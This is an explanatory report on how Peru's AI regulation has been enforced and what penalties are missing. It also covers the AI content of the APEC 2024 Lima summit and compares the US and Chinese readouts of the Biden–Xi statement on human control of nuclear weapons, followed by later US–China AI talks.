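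The delay matters most for impact assessments. Since September, ministries and courts have had to assess high-risk systems before building or deploying them, apparently without the SGTD's rules for doing so. The duty applies even without those rules, and public bodies may write their own guidelines that are consistent with the regulation. Two ministries could therefore assess similar systems quite differently and both claim to have complied. Private firms that choose to assess their systems may use a method they already have.

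There are some signs of activity within the state. In a 2026 resolution, for example, the tax authority SUNAT cited public bodies' duty to adopt an institutional policy on the safe, responsible and ethical use of AI. But adopting a policy is one of the easier duties to meet, and it is little evidence of how an agency's systems treat taxpayers.

Indecopi, one of the bodies meant to receive complaints about AI, has caused a dispute by using AI in some of its own investigations. In July 2026, a report from the PCM reopened the debate over AI in proceedings that can end in a penalty. *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* (Rosales Diaz, 2026) reports that specialists disagreed on whether existing law lets Indecopi do this. The dispute is about due process and the principle of legality, under which a public body may do only what the law empowers it to do. The regulation plainly provides for public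 bodies to use AI, but that doesn't mean an agency may rely on AI when deciding whether to punish someone. A search tool that helps an official find documents is much less of a problem than a system that proposes the decision.

It is unclear whether the SGTD has referred any case to another authority, or whether any authority has opened one because of the regulation. A lack of cases would be weak evidence that the duties that began in September are failing, since they had applied for less than three months by early December. The bans had been in force for more than ten months, so a lack of cases under them would be somewhat more informative, although it could mean that few people break the bans, that few people complain or that nobody is checking for violations.

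The SGTD must report to Congress's science committee by the end of March each year on its AI services and its digital strategies. The March 2027 report will be the first to follow a compliance deadline. It would be a suitable place to publish the number of alerts and referrals, but the decree does not require those figures.

### Objections to the system

Digital rights advocates complain that information is missing. The full title of Hiperderecho's *IA en el Perú* (2025) describes the regulation as ready and the data as pending. The complaint is reasonable, because the final decree dropped the public list of state AI systems planned in the first draft, and neither the 2021 survey nor the 2025 catalogue can fill the gap. Researchers therefore have no good baseline for judging whether the regulation has changed anything.

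The decree does require public bodies to include AI projects in their digital government plans and to publish source code. These documents could reveal a good deal, but someone would have to collect them from each institution, and source code alone doesn't show whom a system has harmed. A simple register would be easier to read and probably easier to enforce.

A second problem is that the SGTD has to both promote and police AI. It helps public bodies design and train systems through the National Centre for Digital Innovation and AI, and it may later have to decide whether one of those systems breaks the rules. If it has spent a year helping a ministry build a tool, it has an obvious reason to be lenient.

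The best argument against using two agencies is that Peru has few specialists in the field, so splitting them might leave neither agency able to do its job. The SGTD also doesn't decide the punishment. But it does decide which cases to pass on, and not all the agencies that receive them are independent of the government. Indecopi is attached to the PCM, and the data protection authority belongs to a ministry. Of the bodies the decree names, only the Comptroller General has constitutional autonomy, and its role is limited to public officials and public resources.

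Lawyers who advise companies tend to emphasise the work that compliance requires. Montezuma describes three "non-negotiable" operational requirements for using algorithms in high-risk settings. Alejandro Morales Cáceres, in a column for the same newspaper, expects data protection officers to become more involved in AI projects because of the duties on governance and transparency (Morales Cáceres (2026), in *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA*). This is sensible advice for a bank, but the regulation makes both the data officer's role in AI and the impact assessment optional for private firms.

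Uncertainty is arguably a bigger burden for companies than the duties themselves. Until the SGTD publishes its guidelines, careful firms have to guess what counts as an adequate explanation or record. Clearer rules would help them, but only a credible penalty would do much about careless firms, which can do little and expect no fine.

### Attempts to change the law

Penalties need a norm with the rank of law, so to add them Congress must either amend Ley 31814 or delegate power to the executive to do so by legislative decree.

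Congress has considered Bill 13553/2025-CR, which would change Article 4 of the law, on the SGTD's role. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros addressed its *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* to the science committee. The bill's stated aim is to ensure that the law takes effect progressively and collaboratively across the country, not to create fines. Fines would require provisions that define offences, set penalties and name an authority to impose them. No amendment adding sanctions to Ley 31814 is known to have passed. A new two-chamber Congress has since replaced the one that received the bill, and unfinished bills normally lapse unless the new legislature revives them.

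The second route opened briefly in 2026. At the end of August, President Keiko Fujimori's government sent the Chamber of Deputies a bill with 66 requests for powers to legislate (Saldarriaga Valverde, 2026, *Gobierno presentó proyecto de delegación de facultades legislativas*). It wanted the powers for 120 days, on subjects ranging from crime and taxes to the modernisation of the state (Gestión, 2026, *Facultades legislativas*). Montezuma noted that the package also covered cybersecurity, digital governance, open finance and financial inclusion. Digital governance might have been broad enough to include penalties for breaking the AI rules, though it isn't clear that the government planned any.

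Congress granted much less than the executive requested. Law 32743, published on 22 October 2026, delegates legislative powers for 90 days, until around 20 January 2027, and only on citizen security and the El Niño climate phenomenon (Bugarin (2026), in *Publican ley que delega facultades al Ejecutivo*). The security part has 12 points, including tighter control of phone lines that criminals use, prison reform and measures against extortion and contract killing. Congress left out the requested powers on digital governance, so it would have to create any general system of fines for AI itself.

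## What did APEC 2024 in Lima say about AI, and what did Biden and Xi agree on nuclear weapons?

In November 2024, while the SGTD was finishing the second version of its AI regulation, Lima hosted the annual summit of APEC leaders. Their joint texts contain very little about AI. The better-known statement, on nuclear weapons, came from a separate meeting between Biden and Xi.

### Peru's agenda for APEC

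APEC promotes trade and economic cooperation around the Pacific. Its 21 members produce almost two-thirds of world GDP and account for half of global trade, according to *APEC Leaders' Week in Peru* (APEC, 2024). They call themselves "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part. APEC's commitments are voluntary, so its declarations create no legal duty for Peru or anyone else.

Peru chaired APEC in 2024 under the theme "Empower. Include. Grow." The *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2024) lists three priorities: inclusive and interconnected trade and investment, innovation and digitalization to help people move into the formal and global economy, and sustainable growth for resilient development.

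Foreign minister Elmer Schialer said that Peru had put the second priority, moving informal businesses into the formal economy, at the centre of the agenda, according to Andina's *APEC Peru 2024* (2024). Informal businesses, such as unregistered workshops or street stalls, operate outside the tax and labour rules and usually struggle to get bank loans or sell to large customers.

Digital tools can make it easier for businesses to operate formally. A trader who can register a business and file taxes by phone loses fewer working days to paperwork, and digital payments leave a record that a lender can check. APEC's *Lima Roadmap to Promote the Transition to the Formal and Global Economies* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2040, encourages members to digitalize registration and tax administration, extend affordable internet access, teach digital skills and widen digital finance. It does not mention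 AI, although the "innovative credit models" it promotes could well use AI.

The roadmap's targets have no numbers. One target is "increases" in the number of informal businesses with access to markets, credit and investment. Senior officials are to evaluate progress by 2040. They approved an implementation plan in Jeju, South Korea, in May 2025, according to Andina's *Peru leads fight against informality at APEC in South Korea*.

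### What the leaders and ministers said about AI

APEC leaders issued the *Machu Picchu Declaration* (2024) on 16 November, and it has one sentence on AI. In paragraph 11, they recognized AI's potential to drive innovation, promote sustainable growth and transform daily life. They also supported privacy and data protection in connection with data flows in that paragraph, but did not mention any risk from AI itself.

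The ministers had gone a little further two days earlier. In paragraph 6 of their statement, they encouraged the "responsible development and application of new technologies" and welcomed the year's discussions on the "benefits and challenges" of AI. They also encouraged members to keep exchanging views and to contribute to international discussions on AI "as appropriate", which each member can interpret for itself. In paragraph 7, they thanked Peru for its Digital Week.

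The leaders may have left out the "challenges" just because they were condensing a longer text. Whatever the reason, neither document sets an AI standard that the SGTD had to include in its regulation. The second consultation on that regulation opened nine days after the summit.

### Digital Week and the August talks

Most of APEC's discussion of AI in Peru took place in August. The trade ministry, Mincetur, ran the third Digital Week from 21 to 25 August, with three days in person and two online, according to Andina's *Foreign Trade Ministry to represent Peru at CTI*. The seminars and panels covered AI, online consumer protection, digital security and the digital transformation of small firms. Andina listed participants from the OECD, UNICEF, the European Commission and the Inter-American Development Bank, among others. The event was mostly about trade, since Mincetur chose digital subjects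 that affect commercial transactions.

On 23 August, Peru's APEC team and the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of academics, business people and officials, held a more specialised meeting in Lima. The programme, PECC's *The Role of Regional Cooperation in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists sessions on AI's benefits and risks, approaches to governing it, and APEC's next steps. César Vílchez, then head of the SGTD, was the keynote speaker.

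APEC's *AI Governance* (2024) reports that Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned against applying one governance model everywhere, because many economies lack the people and resources for it. The SGTD has since faced the same shortage. Alex Pesso of Microsoft argued for rules that focus on high-risk uses. Peru adopted such rules, but the idea can't have come from this meeting, since the 2023 law was already risk-based.

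AI also came up in APEC's technical groups. APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group 2024 Report* (2024) counts 115 digital initiatives across 23 groups that year, including August workshops on public-private partnerships in AI and on adapting professional qualifications to AI. Outside the official meetings, a Lima university and the US embassy held a summit on AI and development. Andina's *APEC for the People* (2024) describes it as part of a public programme linked to Peru's APEC year. The workshops and the summit were for exchanging ideas.

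### The meeting at Xi's hotel

Biden and Xi held a 90-minute bilateral meeting on the sidelines of APEC on the afternoon of 16 November. They met at Xi's hotel, and the other 19 economies, including Peru, took no part. In a White House transcript, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained that the two presidents took turns to host. Xi had come to Woodside, California, in November 2023, so it was Biden's turn to visit.

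Biden and Xi did not sign an agreement on AI or nuclear weapons. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and the two differ. The table compares the White House text, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua.

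| Subject | American readout | China's English readout | Xinhua's Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI so far | Candid and constructive | Same | Same, but on AI "governance" |
| UN resolutions on AI | Each side co-sponsored the other's | Same | Same |
| Risks of AI systems | The leaders affirmed the need to address them | Absent | Absent |
| AI safety | The leaders affirmed the need to improve it | Absent | Absent |
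| International cooperation and "AI for good for all" | Affirmed | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders affirmed the need for human control | The leaders stressed the need for human control | Humans should keep control |
| Military AI | The leaders stressed weighing the risks and developing it prudently and responsibly | Absent | Absent |

The US and Chinese governments' English versions of the nuclear sentence are almost identical, and both refer to the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese text can arguably also be read as saying that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, but the ministry's English version removes the ambiguity.

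The omission of these lines from the Chinese texts doesn't prove that Xi rejected them, because governments choose what to put in a readout. Elsewhere in those texts, Xi called AI a global challenge that needs cooperation. But China did not publish the American line on prudent military AI, so citing it as China's published position would be wrong.

Neither sentence about nuclear weapons mentions AI. The surrounding sentences imply the connection, and a separate news item on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes it explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI".

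Sullivan told reporters that the White House readout would present the point "as an agreement", but the readout uses the verb "affirmed", which suits a shared position better than a negotiated deal.

### How the two sides got there

The United States had held this position since at least 2022. That year its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In February 2023, the United States put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to endorse. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, it removed the wording by November because some states were not ready to accept it.

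Biden and Xi did not make the joint pledge that press reports had predicted for the Woodside summit, according to Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*. They did agree to hold talks on AI risk and safety, but Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) found no express mention of nuclear weapons in Biden's remarks on AI or the American readout. Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, were to keep discussing the nuclear question.

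The US-China AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the conversation turned to politics and trade because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. That September, an international conference in Seoul produced a document on military AI that also supported human control in nuclear decisions, but China declined to endorse it.

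Two months later, China accepted the sentence in Lima. When a reporter asked what had changed since Seoul, Sullivan declined to speculate about Chinese decision-making, but said the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside.

One possible explanation is that the Lima sentence was narrower, covering only the nuclear decision, while the American pledge covered the actions that inform and carry out that decision. China may also have preferred a statement between two equals to a text that Washington was asking many countries to sign. Neither explanation is proven.

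Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, known as Track II, may also have helped. Bunn (2025), a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, argues that these experts can explore ideas more freely than officials can, and that governments can then accept or reject the results. It is not clear that any particular dialogue produced the Lima sentence.

Sullivan said this was the first time the United States and China had made this statement. He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. He said he had no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

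### What the sentence covers

On a narrow reading, the statement rules out a system that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not expressly limit the use of AI for early warning, choosing targets, advising commanders or carrying out an order a person has given.

Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite and radar data and issues a warning of incoming missiles. A second system ranks the possible responses. The president has a few minutes and no independent way to check the warning, and chooses the top-ranked option. Because a human made the decision, the government could say that it had kept its word, even if the warning was false.

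This can reasonably be read as a lack of human control, because the president was in no position to question the machine. But neither readout defines "control", and a government that wanted to use AI more heavily would choose a looser reading. The older American pledge is clearer, since a missile warning is critical to "informing" a decision. The Lima sentence left that pledge in place without extending it to China.

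Arms control specialists have focused on this gap. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends that the two countries discuss AI's role in escalation more generally, including how to handle errors and the risks of people making decisions with AI. A meeting summary from NTI (2026), an American group that works on nuclear risks, suggests using Track II talks to explore joint policies on nuclear "fail-safe" measures, which guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Some of these measures could give leaders more time to decide. In the false-alarm case, an extra half hour would probably help more than a rule about who makes the final choice.

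The statement also has no means of verification. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show which software processes a warning or how often an officer overrules it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* likewise contrasts AI with missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures. An inspector would need access to some of either country's most secret systems, and an engineer could change the software after the visit.

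### Was it worth having?

Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the outcome a "big victory" for Biden. Chatham House is more measured, but says the statement helped by reducing concern that major powers might automate launch decisions and by showing that they could agree on the subject. Experts at a meeting described in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) similarly thought that nonbinding agreements can reduce risk and build trust without the legal weight of a treaty.

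However, neither side had to give anything up. Lawfare had made that point about the American position a year before Lima. MacCarthy and Schonander extend it to both countries, arguing that each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and that the two only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. They still regard the statement as a possible model for later understandings on AI, because neither country's restraint depends on the other's.

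The view that the sentence required no concession fits the United States better than China. If Beijing had conceded nothing at all, it is hard to see why the talks took a year. Lawfare suggested that China might have distrusted the idea simply because it came from Washington. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought China's reluctance might explain why the sentence came at the very end of the main part of the Chinese readout.

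So China probably gave up some ambiguity, and would now find it more embarrassing to openly automate a launch decision. This is a modest gain, and there is no evidence that either country changed any weapons, procedures or software because of the meeting.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The US and China returned to the subject of AI, in broader terms, after Donald Trump took office again in January 2025. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chatham House had suggested just before the summit that the leaders reaffirm the Lima statement, but neither announcement reaffirmed it.

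Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments then formally announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which again differ. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has "AI Dialogue", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

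An incident channel could help with the false-alarm problem if the two militaries used it to check whether a strange event was an attack or a malfunction. The announcements don't specify who would answer a call, what counts as an incident or whether nuclear systems are included.

Trump and Xi met again in November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

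The agreement Bessent described covers far more than the Lima sentence because it applies to every military decision made with AI, not only the use of nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in two ways. "Involved" is a lower bar than "control", since an officer who switches on an air defence system in the morning is arguably involved in everything it shoots down that day. Also, both governments published the Lima sentence, whereas this account of the Shenzhen agreement comes from one American official's television interview.

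Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work. The new dialogue would be the obvious place to explain it. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the dialogue's next round was set for November, but it is unclear whether that round took place.
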